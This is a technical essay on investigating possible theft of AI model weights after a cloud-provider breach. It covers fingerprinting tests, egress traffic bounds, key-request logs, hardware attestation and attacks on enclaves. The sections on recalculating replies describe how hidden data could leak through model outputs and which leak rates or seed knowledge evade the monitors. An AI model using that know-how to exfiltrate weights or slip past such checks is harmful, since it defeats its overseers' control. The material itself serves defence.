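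*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* notes that tests on weights are less reliable when a model has been extensively trained further or had whole parts removed. None of these tests can detect distillation, in which a new model is trained on the original's answers, because the new model does not inherit any weights.

Tests on a model's answers can mislead in the other direction. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) cautions that similar behaviour does not by itself prove inherited weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Their test avoids this error, but it establishes only that the suspect model depends in some way on the lab's training run, which in principle might also be true of a distilled model.

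A lab that has published a smaller model from the same series should also rule out an innocent resemblance. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier methods reliably gave high scores to pairs with a common parent, but had trouble telling pairs of unrelated models from pairs trained separately in the same series. That weakness matters less in a theft inquiry, since neither kind of pair shares weights.

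A score also means little without others to compare it with. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the number for days before they saw that unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. The group's analysis later went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. Checking would be even harder if a lab kept its weights secret, because outsiders would have to trust the lab's own result unless it let someone else make the comparison.

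Even a certain match does not show where the thief got the weights, which may have come from the provider, another provider or an employee's laptop. The lab can narrow this down if the suspect model descends from a version that the lab kept in only one place. It can also prepare by hiding a different mark in each copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes a 128-bit mark that records the time and the data centre or server. Adding the mark takes about a tenth of a second per layer, and the researchers recovered it without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens (words or fragments of words). That is a small amount of training, and they did not test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately. *AttnDiff* (2026) points out that marks cannot protect a copy stolen before the lab added them.

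### When no stolen copy appears

If months pass and nobody sells, publishes or visibly uses the weights, that is some evidence that nobody took them. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a stolen copy would be to have come to light by now, which varies greatly with the thief.

A criminal who wants a ransom has to prove that they have the weights, and one who wants to sell the weights has to find buyers. A company that builds a product on stolen weights exposes the product to testing. But an intelligence service can run the model on its own isolated machines and tell nobody, which leaves the lab with no weights to compare and no service to test. The lab might have a chance of detecting the theft if the state published text from the model, because Kuditipudi and colleagues could recognise a model's descendants from a few hundred tokens of text. However, their method required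 repeating the last part of the original training several times, and the lab would first need a reason to suspect that text.

A thief can wait a long time before using a stolen key. If Microsoft's leading hypothesis is right, Storm-0558 took the signing key by August 2021, at least 20 months before its first known use in May 2023. The delay may have been partly because the key could not be used to access enterprise mail until 2022.

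Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose a lab puts the probability of theft at 20% after searching its logs, and then sees no sign of the weights for a year:

| Likely thief | Chance that a stolen copy would surface within a year | Probability of theft after a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal seeking money | 80% | 5% |
| State using the model privately | 2% | 19.7% |

In the first row, the odds of theft start at 1 to 4. Only 20% of thefts would have stayed hidden, so the odds fall to 0.2 to 4, or about 5%. In the second row, 98% of thefts would have stayed hidden, so the odds barely change. Waiting longer doesn't help much either. If the chance of exposure stays at 2% a year, five years without exposure would lower the lab's estimate only from 20% to about 18%.

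## Network traffic: could a copy of the weights have left unseen?

A thief may never reveal a stolen copy, so the lab also has to look for signs that one left. Network traffic is a promising place to look because model weights are large files that take time to send and add to the traffic total on every meter they pass.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and a slower connection takes proportionally longer.

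Compression research lowers the volume that a thief would need to move: *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports shrinking a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, by a factor of 16 with little loss of ability. That factor starts from 16 bits per weight, so if it also held for a trillion weights, the copy would take up about 125 gigabytes:

| Sending rate | 1 terabyte | 125 gigabytes |
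|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days |

A longer transfer gives the lab more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression* models this with a fixed probability of detection per day. If that probability is 2%, a thief has a 15% chance of going undetected for 93 days and a 79% chance of going undetected for 12. The fixed probability is a simplification, because a faster transfer is also more conspicuous.

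Intruders who stay hidden for a long time can send data out slowly. Mandiant reported an average stay of 393 days for the BRICKSTORM intrusions. In that time, an intruder could move a terabyte at about 0.24 megabits per second, or 2.5 gigabytes a day, which many home internet connections could carry without their owners noticing.

### What sampled flow records can show

Even if a network operator records one packet in every 1,000, its flow records will include about 670,000 packets from a one-terabyte transfer and about 83,000 from the 125-gigabyte copy, assuming full-sized packets of about 1,500 bytes. A 2-kilobyte signing key fits into two packets, and the operator has about a 0.2% chance of recording at least one of them.

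Sampled records also measure large volumes quite accurately. The random error in a count of 670,000 is about 820, the square root of the count. An investigator could therefore estimate the size of a one-terabyte transfer to within about 0.25%, or 2.5 gigabytes, 95% of the time.

A nightly backup and the theft of a model can produce identical flow records, so investigators have to use another record to explain each large flow, such as the backup schedule or an engineer's ticket requesting the transfer.

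A popular model also sends out a lot of legitimate data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that companies running models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. Most of this is unlikely to be text. *Aggressive Compression* assumes that an average user of a text service receives ten 500-word pages a day. At six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes, so a terabyte is a day's text for about 33 million users. Images, voice and video take up much more space, so a lab that sends them should count them separately to avoid obscuring the text traffic.

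### Calculating the largest unexplained transfer

A lab that reports only "We saw no unusual traffic" has not told readers how large a theft could have gone unnoticed. It can calculate that maximum size if it has both a count of all data that left the machines holding the weights and an independent record of what those machines had reason to send, such as the logged size of every reply to a user.

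The two never match exactly, because networks add addressing information to each packet and resend lost packets. The lab therefore needs a baseline of the normal difference between them, measured over a clean period, ideally before the weights arrived or at a site the intruder could not reach. If the lab uses a month in which the intruder was already copying weights, it will count the theft as normal traffic.

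Suppose that over 30 clean days the machines sent an average of 20 gigabytes a day more than the logged replies, and that this excess had a standard deviation (its typical variation from day to day) of 10 gigabytes. The lab from the earlier example, whose provider reported an intrusion on 30 June, now checks the 30 days of June:

| Item | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Logged replies | 30,000 |
| Normal excess, 30 days at 20 gigabytes | 600 |
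| Expected total | 30,600 |
| Measured total | 30,620 |
| Unexplained | 20 |
| Allowance for normal variation | 127 |
| Largest unexplained transfer | 147 |

The allowance comes from the daily variation. High and low days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of a 30-day total is 10 × √30, or about 55 gigabytes. The baseline also comes from only 30 days, which adds another 55 gigabytes of uncertainty. The two combine to √(55² + 55²), or about 77 gigabytes. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit of 127 gigabytes.

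If a thief had sent 147 gigabytes or more past this meter in June, the lab would have measured an excess of 20 gigabytes or less at most 5% of the time. The records all but rule out a full terabyte, which is more than 12 standard deviations above the measured excess. They don't rule out the 125-gigabyte copy. Sampled flow records would have given about the same result as an exact count, because the sampling error on 30 terabytes is only about 7 gigabytes.

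This calculation assumes that one day's excess doesn't affect the next day's. A software update that cut the normal excess from 20 to 15 gigabytes a day at the start of June would break that assumption and hide a transfer of 150 gigabytes. The lab should check for such changes before it relies on the limit, and should apply the calculation to all its machines together, because a thief with access to thousands of them would need to send only a small part of the weights from each.

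Measuring traffic closer to the weights improves the result more than any refinement of the statistics. Suppose the master files are on storage machines that serve no users and send 5 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 0.2 gigabytes. The same calculation gives an allowance of about 2.5 gigabytes, so even the 125-gigabyte copy would be obvious. Normal traffic on the machines that answer users is too large and variable for an allowance this low.

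### Traffic that the lab's meter would not count

The limit of 147 gigabytes applies only to June. If no counts survive from January to May, the only limit on those months is the speed of the connection. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could have sent 10.8 terabytes in one unrecorded day.

A slow transfer can also take longer than the lab keeps its records. At 1 megabit per second, the full copy takes 93 days, and a lab that keeps 30 days of counts would have records of at most 324 gigabytes of it. Full flow records take up a lot of space, but daily totals for 10,000 machines, at 100 bytes per machine per day, come to 365 megabytes a year. A lab can easily keep those for as long as the model matters.

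Daily totals for all 181 days of the example would let the lab look for a transfer too slow to trigger any daily alarm. A terabyte spread evenly over the period adds only 5.5 gigabytes a day, about half of the normal daily variation. The allowance rises to about 590 gigabytes over the whole period, mostly because any error in the baseline repeats every day. The lab could still rule out a full copy if the measured total were close to the expected one. A longer baseline would reduce the allowance.

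Where traffic is measured matters even more after a breach at the provider. The lab usually counts only traffic that enters or leaves its own virtual network, so it would miss an intruder using the provider's underlying systems to copy one of the lab's disks to another tenant's storage. The copy might later leave the data centre as part of that tenant's traffic. No network meter would record a disk that someone carried out of the building.

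The provider has records of its own network traffic, but a total for the whole data centre is of little use. If the data centre sends 10 petabytes a day, a stolen terabyte is 0.01% of one day's traffic. The lab should ask for traffic counts from the specific storage systems and host machines that held its weights, including traffic to other machines inside the provider's network, and repeat the calculation with those figures.

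### Limits on outbound traffic

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected zone. This slows a theft and gives the lab more time to notice it. The limit also helps investigators afterwards, because it restricts how much data could have left on days with no surviving traffic counts.

In the example, 151 days passed between 1 January and the end of May. A cap of 1 megabit per second would have allowed at most 1.6 terabytes to leave in that time, which is still enough for a full copy. Keeping the total below a terabyte would require a cap of about 0.6 megabits per second, and keeping it below 125 gigabytes would require about 0.08 megabits per second. The lab would also need records showing that nobody had raised or bypassed the cap.

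A lab can set very low traffic limits on every connection to the machines that hold its weights except the one that carries replies to users. A service that sends a terabyte of replies a day needs an average of 93 megabits per second, so that connection has to stay open and requires a different check.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced egress limits as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for its more capable models (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and said that its security systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. It expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Setting the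 limits had also forced the company to work out how data flows out of its internal systems, which a lab needs to know to explain its traffic after a breach.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable security controls and claimed that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The claim is modest, and the description gives no rate, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take. For a 3-terabyte model, the times in the first column of the table above would triple.

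Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to a security blogger's account, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it again lists egress limits among ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so readers cannot tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness. Keeping such details from attackers is sensible, but an outside reviewer would need the unredacted report to support a negative finding.

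Both reports exclude the attackers who are hardest to detect. ASL-3 does not aim to stop states with previously unknown attack methods, or sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. It also expected protection to become harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is unevenly developed. A lab with several providers needs to know which of them had egress limits, and from what date.

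### Recalculating the model's replies

The traffic calculation counts every logged reply as legitimate, so it would miss pieces of the weights hidden in the replies. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking for this by having a separate, trusted machine recalculate a sample of the replies.

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or word fragment, not a login token) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone who has the weights, the user's prompt, the reply and the seed can therefore work out which token the software should have chosen at each point. If the server used the reply to send other data, some tokens would have to differ from the expected ones.

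Honest servers produce a few mismatches too, because chips round their results and the rounding can vary with the number of requests a chip is handling. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this made more than one token possible at only about 2% of positions. Their check estimates how likely rounding is to have caused each mismatch, and flags tokens for which rounding is an unlikely cause.

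This limits how much data could pass unflagged. Where the check would accept only one token, the server cannot send any extra information without risking a flag. Where it would accept two, the server can send at most one bit, and where it would accept four, at most two. The sum of these amounts over a whole reply is the most hidden data the reply could carry unflagged, whatever method the thief used.

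Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, on replies of up to 500 tokens to each of 500 prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that less than 0.5% of the information sent could be hidden data. They estimate that for a 1-terabyte model sending about a terabyte of replies a day, this limit raises the time needed to remove the weights from about one day to more than 200. At the same rate, the 125-gigabyte copy would take about 25 days. The check therefore slows a thief greatly, but it would not by itself rule out theft of the smaller copy during a 181-day intrusion.

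Checking replies seems to take a manageable amount of computation. A machine can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once, which is several times more efficient than writing them, and it needs to check only a small sample. A terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per reply, is 500 million replies. If 1% of them contained stolen data, checking about one reply in 5,000, or 100,000 a day, would include around 1,000 of those.

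The false-positive rate is less clear, because the abstract puts it below 1% while the paper's list of contributions gives 0.01%. In a million honest tokens, the first figure would allow just under 10,000 false flags, and the second would mean about 100.

The guarantee also assumes that the checking machine is uncompromised, that the log of prompts, replies and seeds is complete and protected from changes, and that the intruder cannot predict which replies the lab will check. It further assumes that data can leave only through the gateway that delivers replies. After a breach at a cloud provider, this last assumption is the hardest to defend, because the provider runs the network around the gateway. A clean result covers only the row for model outputs in the coverage table.

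### Combining weak evidence from many replies

A single mismatch is rarely worth investigating. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model. A lab that raised an alarm every time would soon stop paying attention, but if it ignored small differences, it could miss someone copying the weights slowly. The paper's method keeps a running score across replies so that weak evidence can add up.

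The lab collects 250 honest replies from a system it trusts. It uses half to decide which mismatches make a reply suspicious, and the other half to estimate how often honest replies look suspicious, with a margin for error. It then starts the score at 1 and multiplies it by some factor after each new reply.

For example, suppose at most 10% of honest replies look suspicious. The method might multiply the score by 5.5 after a suspicious reply and by 0.5 after any other. If exactly 10% of replies are suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic does not raise the score on average. Four suspicious replies in a row would raise the score from 1 to 915. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious reply, and adjusts the factors according to earlier replies.

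The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. A theorem called Ville's inequality implies that a score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5% for the chance that the initial sample gave too low an estimate. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the lab keeps checking. By contrast, a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each use would produce about one per 100 uses.

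The guarantee holds only while honest traffic resembles the initial sample. New software, a new model or a different mix of prompts may require a fresh sample. The lab must also be sure that the sample contains only honest traffic, for the same reason it needs a clean period for its traffic baseline.

For each of four models, the researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies. They considered one thief who did not know the seeds and one who did:

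| Model | Thief without the seeds: median replies before an alarm | Thief with the seeds: streams detected at the highest leak rate tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% |

When the thief did not have the seeds, the method caught the theft in every stream, and it raised no false alarms on honest streams. These results are weaker evidence than the number of streams suggests, because the researchers built the streams by resampling a much smaller set of replies. When the thief had the seeds, the method worked at the higher leak rates for two of the models but almost never for the other two, whose honest replies contained more mismatches that were hard to explain by rounding. At the lowest leak rate, it caught no more than 5.6% of these streams for any model. A busy service sends 250 replies very quickly,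 and a longer test might have caught more. Before deciding how far to trust a clean result after a breach, a lab needs to establish whether the intruder could have learned the seeds.

The leaks that escaped detection carried at most about 0.03 bits per token. At four bytes of text per token, a service that sends a terabyte of text a day produces 250 billion tokens daily. A thief who controlled every reply could therefore take a little under a gigabyte a day. The full one-terabyte copy of the weights would take almost three years, and the 125-gigabyte copy about four and a half months. A signing key would need only about half a million tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that limiting leaks to such rates could slow the bulk theft of weights enough to matter, but would not prevent the theft of small secrets.

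They also tested the classification rule from the earlier paper by Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. It raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest streams for every model and never caught the thief without the seeds. The test was harsh because the earlier paper had left each lab to decide how many flags should raise an alarm. Still, the result shows that a lab cannot adopt the rule as it stands and treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that no weights left.

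Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers, and the company has begun to build something similar. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on 19 October 2026 that a prototype runs on Anthropic's live service and checks that replies come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic, which makes later alterations detectable. The signatures have revealed one extremely rare and harmless fault, which is some evidence that they work in practice. Anthropic does not say how much of its traffic the prototype checks or whether the company has tested the prototype with a staged theft.

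A lab can run these checks on replies sent during a past intrusion only if it kept the prompts, replies, seeds and exact versions of the model and software. Many customers do not want a lab to keep their data, and rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping it for 30 days for its most capable models. If the lab in the example kept data for 30 days, it could recalculate its replies from June, but not those from the first five months. It would be better to run the check continuously and keep the results, which take up little space and need not contain customers' text.

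## Key records and hardware attestation outside the provider's control

A lab can count outgoing traffic and recalculate its model's replies, but after a breach at its provider, many of the other records it needs are on systems the intruder may have controlled, so even an honest provider may be unable to clear itself. A lab can prepare by keeping some evidence where nobody at the provider can change it. The most useful record is a log of every request for the key that decrypts the weights.

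### What makes a second record independent

A common-mode failure is a single fault or compromise that disables several sources of evidence at once. Two logs that would fail together provide little more evidence than one. Before using one record to check another, a lab should find out who operates each system, whose credentials can change the record, where the files are stored, and what fault could affect both.

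Storing logs separately achieves little if the same administrators can delete both copies. Shared credentials are also easy to overlook. If a lab uses its provider's identity service to protect a log store at a different company, an intruder who can forge the provider's login tokens, as Storm-0558 did, may get into that store too.

A copied log has the same gaps as the original. When Microsoft's monitoring agents lost log entries in September 2024, customers who forwarded those logs to another company would have sent incomplete copies.

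| Second record | Operator | Credentials | Storage | What could still blind both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the provider's storage log in another region | Same | Same | Different | Almost any serious compromise of the provider |
| Copy at another company, protected by the provider's logins | Different | Same | Different | Forged or stolen provider logins; entries the provider never wrote |
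| Copy at another company, with separate logins | Different | Different | Different | Entries the provider never wrote |
| Log of a key service that the lab runs on its own premises | Different | Different | Different | A theft that needs no key request; an intruder who is also inside the lab |

The key service's log is the only one that doesn't depend on the provider having recorded anything, but it is still at risk if the intruder reaches the lab's own systems. At Fireworks, an intruder moved from the provider to the company's development machines within a day. The key service therefore needs different administrators and logins from the rest of the lab, and its log needs to be hash-chained like any other.

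### Encrypting the weights under a key held elsewhere

The usual method is envelope encryption. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the key service. The provider stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, neither of which is any use without the master key. Loading the model takes five steps:

1. The lab's deployment system assigns a machine to run model M and records the job.
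2. The machine fetches the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key from the provider's storage.
3. It connects to the lab's key service, proves its identity and sends the encrypted data key.
4. The key service checks that the machine has permission, writes a log entry and decrypts the data key.
5. It returns the data key over a protected connection, and the machine decrypts the weights.

In step 4, the service should write the log entry before it releases the key, and refuse the request if it can't. A logging fault then stops the model from loading, which somebody will notice, instead of releasing a key with no record.

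Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) compares three places to put the key service. (Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.) The choice determines how much the log is worth after a breach at the provider:

| Location of the key service | What an intruder who controls the provider could do | Value of the request log |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service, in the lab's account | Bypass or edit the access rules and decrypt the stored weights | Low, because the intruder may control the log too |
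| A machine the lab controls, elsewhere | Send requests and attack the connection, but not edit the rules | High |
| Inside the protected hardware that runs the model | Cut the service off, or try to break the hardware protection | High only if each entry leaves the provider at once |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how easily the first arrangement can fail. An intruder with the lab's cloud administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, then grant themselves permission to decrypt with a simple rule change. Moving the key service elsewhere prevents this, but the lab must then build and secure its own service.

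Keeping the key where it best protects the weights can weaken the forensic evidence. The research institute RAND defines five security levels for model weights, and for the top two it recommends keeping the key inside the protected hardware, where even the lab's own administrators can't extract it. But this puts both the key service and its log in the provider's building, so the lab should have the service send it a copy of each log entry before releasing a key.

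### Matching key requests to known jobs

In the earlier example, the lab had a record of decryption requests for all 181 days. Suppose that this record came from a key service on the lab's premises and that a machine makes one request each time it loads model M. The lab might account for the requests like this:

| Requests from 1 January to 30 June | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched to a planned load of model M | 2,440 |
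| Repeated by the same machine after a failed load | 14 |
| Made during a test that an engineer had booked | 5 |
| Unexplained | 1 |
| Total | 2,460 |

The unexplained request is 0.04% of the total. An excess that small would go unnoticed in a traffic count, but with key requests, investigators can't make a negative finding until someone explains it, because one released key can decrypt a complete copy of the data.

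The lab needs to match each key request to a job by time, machine and model version, and confirm that the machine then began to answer users. Comparing totals isn't enough, because the total would still be right if an intruder made one request and one planned load never took place. The lab also needs a list of jobs it can trust. If the deployment system runs at the provider, the lab should keep its own copy of the list elsewhere, because an intruder could add a false job to explain a false request.

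Refused requests also matter, because a request for model M's key from an unknown machine may mean that someone already has the encrypted files and is trying to open them.

Even if the provider has lost its storage logs, a lab that can explain every request has evidence that any encrypted copy is useless to a thief who had no other way to get the key.

For models that only a few people are allowed to use, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. If a lab loaded such a model 50 times in 181 days and connected the service for ten minutes each time, the service would be reachable for 500 minutes, or about 0.2% of the period. Nobody could have obtained the key from it over the network during the rest of that time. Keeping the service offline is impractical for a popular model because machines need to load its weights too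 often.

### Thefts that leave no unexplained request

After a machine has loaded the model, its software may keep the data key in memory. An intruder who controls the host could read that key and use it to decrypt files copied from storage, without sending a request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies of the model. Separate keys would narrow down which machine the key came from, but they wouldn't stop the theft, since a thief needs only one copy.

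The key log does not show an intruder reading the decrypted weights from memory. It also looks normal if the intruder takes over machine 17 before the lab assigns it a job, because the key request then comes from the right machine at the right time and matches the job.

The key log also doesn't cover copies that the lab never encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that weights usually exist unencrypted when training ends, and that an insecure backup may defeat the whole arrangement. They suggest destroying the unencrypted version once the encrypted one is ready. A lab that does this should record the date, because the key log provides no evidence about thefts before then.

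A thief with no key may still keep the encrypted files and wait for a way to open them, such as a later break-in at the key service. To prevent the keys to those files from being stolen later, the lab can encrypt the weights again under new keys and then destroy every copy of the old keys. This won't help if the old keys have already leaked or if someone eventually breaks the encryption.

### What a hardware attestation proves

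Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a machine is using it. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and blocks outside access to its memory. This includes access by the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into rented machines. An intruder who controls the provider's software should therefore be unable to read the weights or the data key.

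The lab has to know that this protection was on. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes checksums, called measurements, of the software being loaded. It includes them in an attestation, a statement signed with a key that the hardware protects. The machine sends the attestation and a temporary public key to the lab's key service. If the signature is valid and the measurements match an approved version, the service encrypts the data key so that only the protected machine can decrypt it.

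A request log with attestations is much better evidence than one with only machine names. If nobody forged the attestations, the lab can use the log to show that each key went to approved software in a protected environment. This helps with the host-memory route, which the key log alone couldn't cover.

An attestation describes the software at the time of measurement, so the measurement stays the same if an intruder later uses a bug in the approved program to take control. The lab also has to know that the approved program was safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the provider builds it, the lab can't be sure that nobody has added a way to reveal the weights. They recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code separately and checks that the results are identical.

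The key service should stop accepting a version once someone finds a flaw in it. Otherwise, an intruder can start the old version, break into it and receive the key. After a breach, the lab can search its log for keys released to any version now known to have a flaw, even if nobody knew about the flaw at the time.

A lab can reassess its evidence after a hardware flaw is discovered only if it has kept the full attestations, rather than a note that each one passed. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk records that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which let someone load malicious code beneath the protected environment. A lab with full records could list the machines that received keys before they had the fix, and would have to treat its evidence about those machines as weaker.

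### Attestation on AI accelerators

The processor's protection doesn't automatically extend to the accelerators that run the model. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode, in which they decrypt the weights inside their private memory, turn off debugging features and sign attestations. If the main processor handles the decrypted weights first, it needs a protected environment too, and the lab has to check both attestations.

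The alternative is to attach an accelerator without these features to the processor's protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this less secure because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

The paper treats each accelerator as a single device and leaves the connections between accelerators out of scope. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. The lab would have to show separately that nobody could read the data passing between the accelerators.

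Support also varies between chips. Google's TPU accelerators did not yet have it when elsiejang1 compared chips in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. elsiejang1 also notes that Anthropic runs its models on Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. A lab that uses several kinds of chip needs a separate row in its coverage table for each type of machine.

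In its announcement of the 2025 paper, Anthropic described this as technology it was researching and building. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027 at about 70%. A lab shouldn't count the technology as evidence until it has attestations for the machines that ran its weights.

### Physical attacks and the chipmakers' replies

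Attestations prove little if someone can steal the key that signs them. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company announced TEE.fail, an attack that can steal such keys from current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work with no protection. AMD's protected environments were vulnerable to the same general method.

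*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attack also requires control of the server's operating system. A remote intruder at the provider might have that control but not physical access, whereas a corrupt technician might have both. However, a thief wouldn't need to attack a server that runs the lab's model. They could extract the signing key from a machine of their own and use it to sign a false attestation for a request to the lab.

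Matching requests to jobs would still help. The key service might accept the false attestation, but unless the thief had also copied or created a planned job, the lab would find a request it couldn't explain.

Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and planned no fix, and that there was no evidence of the attack being used outside research. Nvidia had gone further, claiming to protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers", according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with a system that relies partly on processors whose makers exclude physical attacks.

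Chuang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Intel had told them an update could not fix the memory encryption in current processors. Some users have responded by checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only processors on an approved list. A lab could have its provider identify the processors assigned to it, then release keys only to those. The list must predate the intrusion, and the lab must still trust the provider about where those processors are and who has physical access to them.

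Other attacks need no physical access. *TDXRay* (2026) assumes a malicious or compromised cloud operator who controls the host's software, which is close to the case a lab has to investigate. The attack traces which parts of memory a program uses inside Intel's protected machines. This doesn't directly reveal what the memory contains, so it seems better suited to inferring small secrets than to copying a terabyte of weights. But one such secret could be the data key, and the attestation would look normal throughout the attack. The researchers told Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in November 2025.

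In *TDXRay*, a notice on the same work, AMD describes the techniques as known and outside the threat model for its protected machines, and recommends programming methods that limit what such tracing reveals. A lab should read the threat model for its own chips before using an attestation in a negative finding. If the intruder could have used a method that the chip maker excludes, the attestation is weak evidence that the method wasn't used.

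### Google's and Microsoft's records of staff access

Where a lab has no attestations, it may have to rely on the provider's own assurances about its staff and systems. The main ones differ in how much a tenant can check:

| Assurance | What a tenant can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Access Transparency | The entries it receives, and whether a staged support case produces one | That every relevant access creates an entry |
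| Google's external key tools | Every key request that reaches a service outside Google | The reason given, and what Google's systems do with the key or data afterwards |
| Microsoft's Customer Lockbox | The requests it received and its own answers | That nobody used an exception or another route |
| AWS's no-operator-access design | The software on its own attested machines, and the scope of the outside review | That the hardware and management systems match the design |

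Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of times Google staff accessed their content, with a reason for each. A customer can test it by opening a support case that requires someone at Google to look at a decoy file. If an entry appears, the log works for that kind of access, but it might not record an intruder who reached the storage system without using the tools meant for staff. An intruder using a stolen staff account might leave an entry, but with a plausible reason. Google also leaves some accesses out of the log, for example when the law forbids it to tell the customer.

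Google's External Key Manager lets a customer keep a key with an outside company, which then has its own record of Google's requests to use it. With Key Access Justifications, Google also attaches a reason to each request, and the customer can refuse the request. The outside company's log is independent evidence that a request took place, but the reason comes from Google, and a compromised Google system might supply a false one.

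Ordinary Google storage services also decrypt the data on Google's machines and may keep a data key for a while, so one key request can cover many reads. To know that only approved software received the key, the lab would have to combine the external key with attestation.

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or reject a support engineer's request for access to the customer's data. The customer can verify which requests it received and how it answered them. Some emergency access and access under legal demands bypass this process. An intruder who impersonates someone else also bypasses it, so an empty Lockbox record is weak evidence against an intrusion at Microsoft. Storm-0558, for example, used forged user tokens, which wouldn't have triggered a Lockbox request.

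### AWS's claim that its staff have no access

AWS makes a stronger claim about Nitro, the hardware and software beneath its rented machines. It says that no person or system can log in to the host servers, read the memory of rented machines or access data on their encrypted disks, and that its staff can use only a limited set of management tools, which cannot reach customer data. If this held throughout an intrusion, investigators could rule out several kinds of theft without searching the logs.

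AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review the design of its Nitro System. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, found no gap that would undermine AWS's seven security claims. They relied mostly on AWS's documents and interviews with its engineers, and did no hands-on testing. They did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro hardware cards or physical security, and they made no general assessment of the services that manage rented machines. They could not confirm that the finished system matched its design.

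The review is therefore good evidence that AWS didn't design a way in for its staff, but much weaker evidence that an intruder didn't get in through a fault. It also can't cover changes made after the period reviewed.

The claim is also limited to rented machines and their encrypted disks. A lab's master files are often in a separate storage service, and Redford and Kuan note that customers can still choose unencrypted disks. An intruder with the lab's own administrator account could use the lab's permissions without breaking any of AWS's barriers.

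AWS has since added assurances that the restrictions on operators are part of its service terms and also apply to AI accelerators (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). These terms give the lab a remedy if AWS breaks them, but they aren't evidence that AWS has complied.

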